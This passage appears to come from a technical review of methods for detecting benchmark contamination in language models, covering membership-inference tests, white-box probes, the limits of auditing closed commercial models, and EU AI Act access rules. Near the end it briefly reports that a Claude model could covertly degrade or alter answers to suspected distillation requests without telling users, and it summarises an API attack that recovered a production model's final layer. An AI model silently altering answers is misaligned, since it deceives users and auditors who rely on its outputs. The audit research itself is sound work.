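The 11 models also provide less independent evidence than 11 models trained on different data would. Nine of them trained on the Pile and the other two on Dolma, so the 129 pairs of a model and a training dataset involve only 19 different datasets. These datasets are samples from large sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and medical papers, which supplied far more training text than a benchmark of 1,000 questions would. The results therefore do not show that the method could detect such a benchmark in pretraining data.

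### Did the dates do the work?

The unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in age or subject could explain part of the high AUC, as they did for Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA. Lau and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

First, they trained a classifier on the words and characters of the texts, without a language model. It separated the seen and unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.72. At a 5% false-positive rate, it found none of the training datasets, while the contamination test found 89%. The datasets differ in ways unrelated to exposure, but this classifier could not reproduce the test's result.

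Second, they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on GSM8K, on a set of programming problems called MBPP, on both, or on neither. A text classifier can tell these two datasets apart perfectly. The contamination score separated them only when the model had seen one and not the other:

| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K score | MBPP score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
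| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

This is good evidence that the score responds to exposure and not just to the type of text. However, the model was trained on the data four times, which is much stronger exposure than a benchmark usually gets in pretraining.

Third, they fine-tuned 14 models once on random selections from 16 datasets, so neither date nor subject determined which ones a model saw. The new method's AUC was 0.86, below CoDeC's 0.95 and Min-K% Prob's 0.88 but above SaMIA's 0.84. Zlib fell to 0.55, close to guessing. A simpler text-only test, which counts how often the model predicts the next token correctly without any context, scored higher than the new method, at 0.92 to 0.94 for the same number of queries.

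The researchers expected this simpler test to do well because fine-tuning fits a model closely to a few datasets. On the original models it did much worse, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.79. But the original comparison, unlike the fine-tuning one, depends on dates. The experiments show that context changes carry information about exposure, but they don't show how much of the 0.952 came from that information.

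### What the earlier text-only methods report

SaMIA (also written SA-MIA) gives a model the first half of a text, samples ten continuations, and measures what share of the words in the real second half appear in each continuation. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaneko, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports AUCs of 0.60 to 0.66 on WikiMIA for four open-weight models, or 0.62 to 0.71 with an adjustment for repetitive output. Without the adjustment, AUCs were 0.53 to 0.56 for the shortest texts and 0.71 to 0.80 for the longest, although longer texts may also contain more clues to their age.

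These figures are somewhat higher than the 0.56 in the comparison on open models. SaMIA's 0.84 after fine-tuning suggests that it can detect recent, concentrated exposure but usually misses exposure during ordinary pretraining.

In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) present SimMIA, which repeatedly samples the next word at each position and measures how close the samples are in meaning to the correct word. It compares the results with and without a set of passages that the model has not seen. On WikiMIA, the average AUC was 0.72 to 0.73, depending on text length. A version that counts only exact matches reached 0.78 to 0.80. In Lau and colleagues' comparison, SimMIA's AUC ranged from 0.35 on one OLMo model to 0.88 on one Pythia model.

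The unseen passages need to resemble the text being tested. When Yi and Li took them from other sources, such as GitHub or scientific papers, SimMIA's AUC on one model fell from 0.70–0.75 to 0.50–0.60. This may partly explain the uneven results.

Yi and Li also tested commercial models and reported AUCs of 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.76 for GPT-5-Chat. SaMIA reached only 0.57 to 0.66 on the same models. But the members were Wikipedia texts about events added in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members dated from March to September 2025. With a gap of more than eight years, a detector could use many clues other than exposure to tell the two groups apart.

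The figures also changed when other researchers repeated the test. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* reports an AUC of 0.61 for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 on GPT-5-Chat. Its own method, which uses both seen and unseen passages as context, reached 0.66 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.91 on GPT-5-Chat. That method depends on correctly labeling passages as seen or unseen, and an auditor of a closed-data model can only assume those labels. When the researchers swapped three of the seven passages in each group, the method's AUC on an open model fell from 0.85 to 0.49.

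Both word-by-word methods use the model heavily. For a 32-word text, SimMIA with ten samples per position needs 31 × 10 × 2 = 620 sampled words, compared with at most 32 queries per text for the method that uses selected positions. Auditing 100 such texts with SimMIA would take 62,000 sampled words.

### The trial on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then applied their method to five models through commercial interfaces: Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested older sources and benchmarks that the models had probably seen. As controls, they used 25 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition and 99 Reddit posts from 2026.

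The table gives some of the scores for the first three models. If the test works, Wikipedia and the older benchmarks should score clearly higher than the controls.

| Dataset | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| HumanEval | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| AIME 2026 (control) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
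| Reddit 2026 (control) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Wikipedia scores about the same as new Reddit posts on Kimi-K2.6, slightly lower on DeepSeek-V3, and higher on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the 95% intervals overlap. The training cutoffs of Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are unknown, so those models may have seen some of the control texts. That would make contamination harder to detect, but it is unlikely to explain why MMLU scores below the controls.

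The researchers' main explanation is that strong models already predict familiar prose and benchmark text almost perfectly. Context can correct only predictions that were wrong without it. Over 1,600 positions, it could correct up to 800 predictions for a model that is right half the time, but at most 32 for a model that is right 98% of the time, so the second model's score depends on a handful of changes. How often context helps rather than harms also varies for reasons unrelated to exposure. A small Pythia model averaged 0.09 on datasets it had not seen, while the controls scored between 0.30 and 0.52 on these three models.

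Kimi-K2.6's score on GSM8K has a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.20, well below the 0.39 to 0.53 for Reddit, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GSM8K questions resemble each other more than Reddit posts do, and similar questions in the context may help even a model that was trained on them. Zawalski and colleagues found that adding labels or changing the spacing lowered CoDeC scores even on training data, because the context then gave useful information about the format. A control for GSM8K should therefore use new grade-school math problems in the same format rather than Reddit posts.

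The Claude audits failed for a different reason. The method works only if the model continues the supplied text, so the researchers placed that text in the prefill, a feature some providers have withdrawn from newer models. Without context, 93% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies and 94% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were conversational instead of continuing the text. The correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions.

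When context changed whether Claude predicted the next token correctly, this was usually because Claude had switched between continuing the text and answering as an assistant. The high scores mean little. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00 on MATH problems based on only three changes, all in one text. It scored 0.95 on medical papers because context led it to reformat the text or comment on it. Neither Claude model had any changes on the AIME problems, so their scores were undefined.

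Wording the request differently might help. On open models, Lau and colleagues found that the correct token was the top prediction at 73% of positions with a prefill, but at less than 2% when they put the text in an ordinary user message without telling the model to continue it. Yi and Li instead explicitly asked chat models to return only the next token. That instruction needs no prefill, but nobody has shown that it would make the context test work on Claude.

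The validation on open models could not have revealed either failure. Those models had at most 14 billion parameters and often predicted the next token wrongly. The researchers tested chat-trained versions too, and the AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.98, but they gave them the text directly, without a chat interface. A high AUC on small open models therefore does not show that a test will work on a large commercial one.

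An auditor can check this on the target model by comparing text it almost certainly trained on, such as old Wikipedia articles, with new text of the same kind. If the old text does not score higher, the test cannot show whether the model saw a benchmark. Even if it does, the difference in age, rather than training, could be the cause.

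## Reading a model's internal activations

Someone who downloads a model's weights can usually avoid the failure seen with Claude, because they can query the model without going through a chat interface. They can also run every text-based and probability-based method without the developer's help, as long as they have any other materials it requires, such as STAMP's private rewordings. Among models with undisclosed training data, those with open weights are therefore the easiest to audit, and Zawalski and colleagues report strong evidence of memorization in some of them.

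Weights also make three further kinds of measurement possible:

- **Activations.** A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (4,096 numbers in Meta's LLaMA2-7B). Exposure might leave traces there that the final probabilities do not show.
- **Gradients.** Training on a text that the model has already learned should require smaller changes to the weights.
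- **Fine-tuning.** The tester can train the model on a benchmark and measure how much it changes. A model that already knows the benchmark should change less.

Few methods in the 2025 survey use these measurements, but researchers have proposed several others.

### DICE: comparing a clean and a contaminated version

Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DICE*, look for contamination that entered during fine-tuning, including training on reworded benchmark questions. Their method has four steps:

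1. The tester fine-tunes the original model twice, once on general instructions and once on a mixture that includes benchmark questions.
2. The tester gives each benchmark question to both versions and compares their activations for the last token, layer by layer.
3. The tester picks the layer where the two versions most often differ most.
4. The tester trains a small neural network to tell the contaminated version's activations at that layer from the clean version's.

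For a question x, the layer that differs most is:

$$\ell^*(x) = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \lVert h_\ell(x;\text{contaminated}) - h_\ell(x;\text{clean}) \rVert_2$$

Here h is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. In three experiments with LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, the chosen layers were 29, 30 and 31 of 33.

For the main test, the researchers split GSM8K's test set in half and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on general instructions plus the first half. The table shows each method's AUC for distinguishing this model from the clean version.

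| Questions used in the test | DICE | Min-K% Prob | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, used in fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Second half, not used | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Paraphrases of the first half | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K problems with larger numbers | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

DICE also had AUCs above 0.99 on a model fine-tuned on the paraphrases instead of the originals. But these figures do not show that it would work on another organization's model. Each test runs the same questions through two different models, and the classifier appears to have been trained on activations from the same two models. It could therefore succeed by distinguishing the models through any difference that fine-tuning left. In the paraphrase test, only the fine-tuned model was new to the classifier.

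DICE also flags the second half of GSM8K, which the model was not trained on. Tu and colleagues intend this, because they count training on similar questions as "in-distribution contamination". An auditor therefore cannot tell from a flag whether the benchmark itself leaked. Heavy training on paraphrases of the first half raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 4% to 30% on that half and from 6% to 30% on the other, so the model had apparently learned to solve this type of problem, not just the leaked items. Across 11 models, DICE's average score also rose with accuracy, even on benchmarks unlike GSM8K (R² between 0.61 and 0.75), so the score may partly reflect training in mathematics.

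DICE also requires the original model and labeled examples, so it suits a model fine-tuned from a published base, which the tester can use to make clean and contaminated versions. If the benchmark leaked during pretraining, the base is already contaminated and the tester has no clean version to compare. The classifier works for only one model, because another model's activations have different meanings and may differ in length.

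### A probe trained on planted texts

Outsiders rarely have labeled examples of a model's pretraining data. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, create substitutes by planting texts in a copy of the model:

1. The tester collects 100 to 200 texts that the model cannot have seen, either because they are newer than the model or because ChatGPT has just written them.
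2. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on a random half of these texts.
3. The tester runs all the texts through the copy and trains a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two halves apart from the last token's activations in one layer.
4. The tester runs the suspect text through the original model and applies the probe to its activations.

The table compares the better of two versions of the probe with the best of up to six gray-box methods. ArxivMIA is a dataset of scientific abstracts that the researchers built for this study.

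| Test | Model | Probe's AUC | Best gray-box AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| WikiMIA | OPT-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ArxivMIA | TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| PubMedQA, planted once | 1.4-billion-parameter model | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CommonsenseQA, planted twice | 1.4-billion-parameter model | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In WikiMIA and ArxivMIA, the unseen texts are newer than the seen ones, so the probe may have detected differences in age. The results in the last two rows avoid that problem because they come from a model that Oren and colleagues deliberately contaminated. With about 800 seen and 800 unseen questions in each test, chance can move an AUC by almost 0.03 in either direction. The probe's result on PubMedQA is therefore barely better than guessing, and its result on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

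Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, criticizes two features of the design. The method relies on the untested assumption that brief fine-tuning leaves the same kind of trace as pretraining. The probe also reads the activations after the model has processed the whole text and a question asking whether the text is correct. Activations at that point may reflect how well the model can judge the answer, so the probe could separate two groups of benchmark questions by difficulty. Braun recommends reading the activations before the model sees the answer.

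Braun also built a stricter test, which first checks whether a classifier can separate the two groups without using the suspect model. On WikiMIA the classifier was right 86% of the time, so the test gives no verdict. On matched texts from the Pile it was right 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The activation test then found no contamination in any of four comparisons, using Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

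The last experiment used PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Oren and colleagues had planted a random part of it in their training data, so the seen and unseen questions should not differ systematically. The activation test found no clear sign of contamination with either seven or 50 copies. One of the four p-values was 0.0075, but it rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for random variation in the baseline. The test detects only linear patterns that change from layer to layer, so the activations may still contain traces of exposure.

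### Kernel divergence: fine-tuning on the benchmark

Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, give one score to a whole dataset. The tester runs every item through the model and records its activations in the final layer. For each pair of items, the tester calculates a similarity between 0 and 1, which is higher when their activations are closer together. The tester then fine-tunes the model on the dataset for one pass and calculates the similarities again. The score is:

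$$S = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i,j}\left|\Phi_{ij}\,\log\frac{\Phi_{ij}}{\Phi'_{ij}}\right|$$

Here Φ is a pair's similarity before fine-tuning, Φ′ is its similarity afterward, and E corrects for the size of the dataset. A pair whose similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.3 contributes 0.42 to the sum, while one that falls from 0.6 to 0.55 contributes 0.05. Large changes suggest that the items were new to the model, so the minus sign gives more contaminated datasets higher scores.

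The researchers mixed seen and unseen texts in 21 proportions, from 0% to 100% seen, and checked whether the score rose with the share of seen texts. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.990 across three datasets, compared with 0.966 for perplexity and 0.964 for Min-K% Prob, though perplexity did better on one dataset. But the unseen texts in all three datasets are newer than the seen ones, so a score that tracked only the age of the texts would also rise with the share of seen texts.

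Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on six parts of the Pile, using texts from its training and validation sets. The average correlation was 0.944, but they give no results for other methods and do not name the model. A high correlation is also easier to get than a high AUC, because even a small, accidental difference between the two groups' averages can produce a steady trend as seen texts replace unseen ones.

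They then used the method to rank 11 benchmarks from most to least contaminated for each of 13 open-weight models. The table gives the average ranks.

| Benchmark | Items | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 |
| MMLU, high-school psychology | 544 | 2.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 3.5 |
| MMLU, professional psychology | 798 | 4.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 4.8 |
| MMLU, professional law | 1,101 | 5.1 |
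| GSM8K | 1,319 | 6.5 |
| PIQA | 3,084 | 8.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 8.9 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 9.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 10.0 |

Apart from OpenBookQA, the benchmarks are in order of size. With four items per training step, one pass takes 125 steps for MATH-500 and about 2,500 for HellaSwag. More steps probably change the activations more, and the correction E may not fully remove this effect. The controlled tests could not have revealed it because they kept the size of each dataset fixed. An auditor should therefore compare samples of equal size. Even then, the score has no threshold for calling a benchmark contaminated, and the researchers warn against comparing scores across models.

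### Detectors from late 2025 and 2026

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how early in the layers a model's answer settles. The method applies the model's final prediction step to the activations at each layer, which shows the digit the model would output if it stopped there. A small neural network then flags math problems on which the answer settles unusually early. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it flagged 96% of the contaminated problems and 6% of the clean ones, while perplexity flagged 88% and 1%. On reworded problems, it flagged 63% and 2%, while perplexity flagged 29% and 0.4%.

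The contaminated problems were ones that the model could complete word for word, and the clean ones came from newer and different benchmarks, so the detector could be responding to the type of problem rather than to exposure. In a more controlled experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned a model heavily, with 32 passes over a set of problems. The detector did respond to exposure, but the share of problems it flagged rose only from 2% to at most 45%, although the model could by then reproduce 79% of the problems exactly.

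In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use gradients to calculate how one training step on each text would change a small set of added weights. They describe the size, location and concentration of these changes, and a classifier trained on 30% of the labeled texts uses the descriptions to predict whether the rest were in the training data. On WikiMIA with LLaMA-7B, its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for Min-K%++. When the researchers trained it on scientific papers and tested it on WikiMIA, the AUC was 0.66.

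They also tested it on the Pile data from Duan and colleagues, where the average improvement over the best other method was 1.3% for Pythia-6.9B and 16.6% for LLaMA-7B. The larger gain is doubtful evidence of better detection because Meta assembled LLaMA's training data separately, so the Pile's division into training and test texts does not reliably show which texts LLaMA was trained on. For LLaMA-7B, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on the Pile's math problems, probably by picking up other differences between the training and test texts.

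*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) takes one reversed training step to make an answer less likely, then measures how much the model's activations and predictions shift. The paper reports that this substantially outperforms methods based on probabilities. But its seen examples are correct facts used in fine-tuning, while its unseen examples are newer facts or questions paired with wrong answers, and a model can often distinguish a wrong answer from a right one without having trained on either. The paper is also inconsistent about the signal, since memorized examples shift less than others according to its abstract but more according to its introduction.

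### Do white-box methods beat gray-box ones?

In published comparisons on the same models and texts, white-box methods usually score better than methods that use only token probabilities. None of these comparisons is fair, though. Many of the white-box detectors are trained on labeled examples, while perplexity and Min-K% Prob use none. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same examples but given only token probabilities, like the regression in dataset inference.

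Training on labeled examples also makes date-based confounding worse, because a classifier can learn whatever separates old texts from new ones. On WikiMIA, Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier has a higher AUC than any of the white-box results above.

White-box access has not shown a clear advantage on the planted benchmarks, which avoid the problem with dates. Liu and colleagues' probe scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the best gray-box method, a difference that chance could explain. For the model trained on 50 copies of PIQA, the gray-box test of question order gave a p-value of about zero, while Braun's activation test detected nothing. The first test uses the order of questions in the file, while the second uses individual questions. An auditor with the weights can run both, but currently has better reason to trust the question-order test.

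## What an outside auditor can obtain from a closed model

The question-order test needs probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, and the activation methods need the weights. Customers of the leading closed models can get neither. Vendors have also removed several features that simpler tests relied on, so an audit that worked on an older model may not work on its successor.

### What customers get in late 2026

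The table shows what two vendors offer a paying customer. The OpenAI columns are based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* as of November 25, 2026, and the last column is based on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* as of December 4. "Not listed" means the feature does not appear in the vendor's guide.

| Feature | GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
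|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of temperature | No | Only with reasoning off | No |
| Probabilities of generated tokens | No | Only with reasoning off; up to 20 alternatives per position | Not listed |
| Probabilities of supplied text | No | No | Not listed |
| Prefill | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Fine-tuning | Closed to new customers | Closed to new customers | Not listed |

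OpenAI's two strongest models in the table always reason before they answer, so users can't set a temperature or request log-probabilities. The other three allow both when reasoning is turned off. With reasoning off, an auditor could run Self-Critique, the detector for contamination from reinforcement learning, on GPT-6 Luna, because the method needs log-probabilities for only three alternatives per position. But the result would not apply to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI may have trained on different data. It also would not show how much exposure to the benchmark raises Luna's score with reasoning on.

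Claude Fable 5.2 also reasons before every reply, which interferes with tests that request one word at a time. The reasoning counts toward the reply's length limit, so a request with a very low limit can end before any text appears. Anthropic found that telling the model to answer without deliberating does not stop the reasoning at medium effort or above.

If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each one-word answer, at $40 per million output tokens, the reasoning alone would cost about $38 for the 3,200 queries in the standard audit by Lau and colleagues, compared with roughly $6 in total on Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor can afford that, but the larger problem is that the test is meant to measure the model's immediate prediction, and the model would be answering after reasoning.

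Companies that host open-weight models can be less restrictive. The services that Lau and colleagues used for Kimi-K2.6 and the DeepSeek models still accepted prefills, but the Kimi-K2.6 service did not allow a temperature of 0, so they ran that model at 0.6.

### What the vendors have withdrawn, and why

Shi and colleagues could run Min-K% Prob on GPT-3 because OpenAI's older interface returned probabilities for text the user supplied. The models that ran on that interface are no longer available. A list in the OpenAI developer forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated* gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for three of them: babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

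Probabilities for generated text are also becoming harder to get. Reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, according to an error message quoted in another thread on the forum (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*), though one user still got some from GPT-5.1. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do return them, but OpenAI will shut both down on January 14, 2027, and GPT-5.1 on April 1.

These retirements also make audits hard to repeat. After GPT-5 and o3 shut down on December 11, 2026, an outsider can recheck results on them only by arranging dedicated capacity with OpenAI, which is possible in some cases.

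OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps. Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never used it can't start. Since July 2, organizations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can't train new ones either. The remaining customers can train new models until January 6, 2027.

The closure of the fine-tuning service rules out the few detection methods that depend on it and leaves auditors with no way to create a case of known contamination. Golchin and Surdeanu used the service to deliberately contaminate GPT-3.5 and confirm that their tests could detect the contamination. Auditors can still use new questions as a negative control on a closed model.

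In October 2025, Anthropic still recommended prefill (writing the start of the model's reply for it) in its documentation, but did not support it when the model reasoned before answering. The Claude 4.6 models, released in early 2026, reject prefills, probably because a reply that must begin with reasoning cannot begin with the customer's text.

Some newer closed models also fix the temperature. According to *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer's forum post, Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any temperature other than the default. For a later model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifies that the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. CDD compares samples taken at temperature 0.8 with a reply at 0, so it can't run in its published form on these models. An auditor could take every sample at 1.0, but would first have to recalibrate the method on models with known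 exposure.

Visible reasoning can also reveal contamination, as when GPT-5.2's reasoning included a memorized detail, the Django release that introduced a parameter. Anthropic gave customers the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7. For the Claude 4 models, it had a different model summarize the reasoning and referred customers who needed the full text to its sales team. Customers of current models receive a summary or no readable reasoning, plus an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that they pass back to Anthropic unchanged in longer conversations. A summary could easily omit the version number or remembered phrase that an auditor is looking for.

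Vendors give brief reasons for hiding their models' reasoning. A commenter in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output* appears to quote Anthropic's documentation, which gives "preventing misuse" as the purpose of the summaries. OpenAI named competitive advantage among its reasons for withholding the raw reasoning when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024.

One concern behind such restrictions is distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 could originally degrade or alter its answers to suspected distillation requests without notifying the user. After criticism from researchers, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

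A contamination audit sends thousands of similar prompts, so it could easily look like distillation. If a safeguard silently altered the answers, the auditor would be measuring the safeguard instead of the training data. With Claude Fable 5.2, a declined request returns a refusal and its category, and one category covers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Customers can have another model answer declined requests, but an auditor should leave that option off and count the refusals separately.

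### Customers, evaluators, institutes and regulators

Paying more or proving one's identity does not necessarily give a customer deeper access. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organizations, for example for cybersecurity work. The model has the same basic settings as Claude Fable 5.2, so a verified customer still cannot use prefill or choose a temperature.

An evaluator working under an agreement with the developer can see more. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, could read GPT-5's reasoning when it evaluated the model before its release in 2025. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, but planned to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. The developer decides who gets such access and what they may examine. These reviews concern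 dangerous behavior, and reading a model's reasoning does not give an evaluator access to its training data.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, test some models before release, but they too need the developer's consent. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Government institutes can keep their own test questions private over many model generations, which helps them compare scores on public and unseen questions. These institutes have no general power to search a company's training data.

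Only a regulator can demand information that a developer does not want to give, and only for the purposes that the law allows.

### The case for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that prompts and replies are a poor basis for judging a system. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and will miss any failure those inputs don't trigger. The auditor also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, and a model's explanations of its own behavior are often unreliable. With white-box access, an auditor could use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine activations, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal.

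The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. For contamination, this is the stronger part of the argument, because an auditor cannot tell what a model was trained on even from its weights. With the training data, an auditor could search for a benchmark question and settle whether it was there, at least if the search also caught rewordings. Lau and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues to support the narrower point that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a developer trained on specific data.

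Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the public interface to recover the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They combined log-probabilities with a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely. Full weights would be far more valuable to a competitor or a criminal. Training data can contain licensed or personal text, and its selection is a trade secret. Anthropic said the text redacted from the report on Claude Opus 4.6 either could increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit.

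Casper and colleagues respond that an auditor does not need a copy of the model to examine it. A developer could offer an interface that runs the auditor's computations and returns only the results, or let auditors work at a secure site. Contracts could bind auditors to secrecy, as they do in other industries.

A contamination check would require even less disclosure than most audits, because the developer could search its data for a benchmark and return only the matching passages. The auditor would still have to trust that the search covered all the data, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The auditor could partly check this by including some texts that the model can recite at length, since a search that fails to find them is probably incomplete. This arrangement works less well for a private benchmark, because the auditor would have to show the questions to the developer.

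### What European law provides

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a regulator some of this access. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

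The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the type and origin of the training data and how the developer filtered it. Developers of most free and open-source models are exempt from this duty, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

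Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documentation is not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Because the Act does not prohibit contaminated benchmarks, the Commission would need another reason to investigate, such as doubts about the documentation or about test results that a developer relied on when assessing a serious risk. The Act gives customers and independent researchers no right of access.

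The public gets a summary of the training content, which developers of open models must publish too. Under the template the Commission issued in July 2025, developers name large public datasets and, for text copied from the web, list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. They can describe licensed, user-provided and synthetic data more generally.

Such a summary can show that a developer copied pages from a site that hosts benchmarks, but not which pages. It can also omit a benchmark that the developer trained on if the benchmark is too small to count as a large dataset. GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is far below that size, with only 448 items.

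The general-purpose AI code of practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter commits developers of models with systemic risk to giving some independent evaluators free access after release, including to the models' written reasoning where it exists. Because this access is meant for monitoring dangers such as help with making weapons, an evaluator checking a mathematics score for contamination would have a weak claim to it.

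### How developers search their own data

Developers can compare a benchmark with the training data directly. They usually search for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that occur in both. In the earlier example, "Mirela packs 7 crates with 18 lemons each and gives away 9 lemons" is a run of 13 words, so a search for 13-word matches would find any exact copy. If a copy replaced "gives away" with "donates", no run of 13 words in the whole question would match, and the search would miss it.

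OpenAI used this kind of search for GPT-3 in 2020. It had meant to remove overlapping text before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. So OpenAI compared the model's scores on whole benchmarks with its scores on the questions that had no match. On PIQA, the test of physical common sense, the search flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the rest than on the whole benchmark. As with other such comparisons, the flagged questions may also have been easier.

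In 2023, Meta searched Llama 2's training data for benchmark questions. It flagged a token in a question if that token was part of a run of more than ten tokens that also appeared in the training data, allowing up to four tokens in the run to differ. Meta counted a question as clean if less than 20% of its tokens were flagged.

Recent disclosures can be much less specific. In a public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5's training, Anthropic says it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". That description does not show whether a particular benchmark was in the data, what counted as a match or how many questions Anthropic removed.

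The 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives more detail about another kind of leak. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information on the web, a model can come across the answers while taking the test. An improved check found three more cases of this among the single-agent results, and Anthropic marked them wrong, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

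For a version with several agents, the check flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and eight of the answers were still correct. An outsider could repeat the test, but would need the records of Anthropic's original runs to find out how many leaks the check missed.

Outsiders also have difficulty verifying a developer's search of its training data, because they would need the data, the matching rule and the result for each question. If the developer published only the list of flagged questions, outsiders could still compare the model with others on flagged and unflagged questions. A larger advantage on the flagged ones would support the finding. If the developer reports that no questions matched, outsiders can't make this comparison.

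Full disclosure is rare. Angulo and colleagues studied 41 company documents and evaluation papers, using two outside coders. None addressed all five routes to contamination in the study, which range from leaked questions to answers found during a test. The coders often disagreed about how to apply the categories, so the finer comparisons are less reliable than this overall result.

### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

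A case from July 2026 shows what outsiders can do when the training data is public. Soofi S is an open model for German and English from a German research consortium. It has 31.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe each source of training data and estimate that others could reconstruct about 99% of the mixture. The main exception is a licensed newspaper archive.

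One of the published datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in both languages. Shortly after the model's release, people who examined it found reworded questions from GPQA's test set, including the widely used Diamond subset. The consortium checked its pipeline and confirmed the finding.

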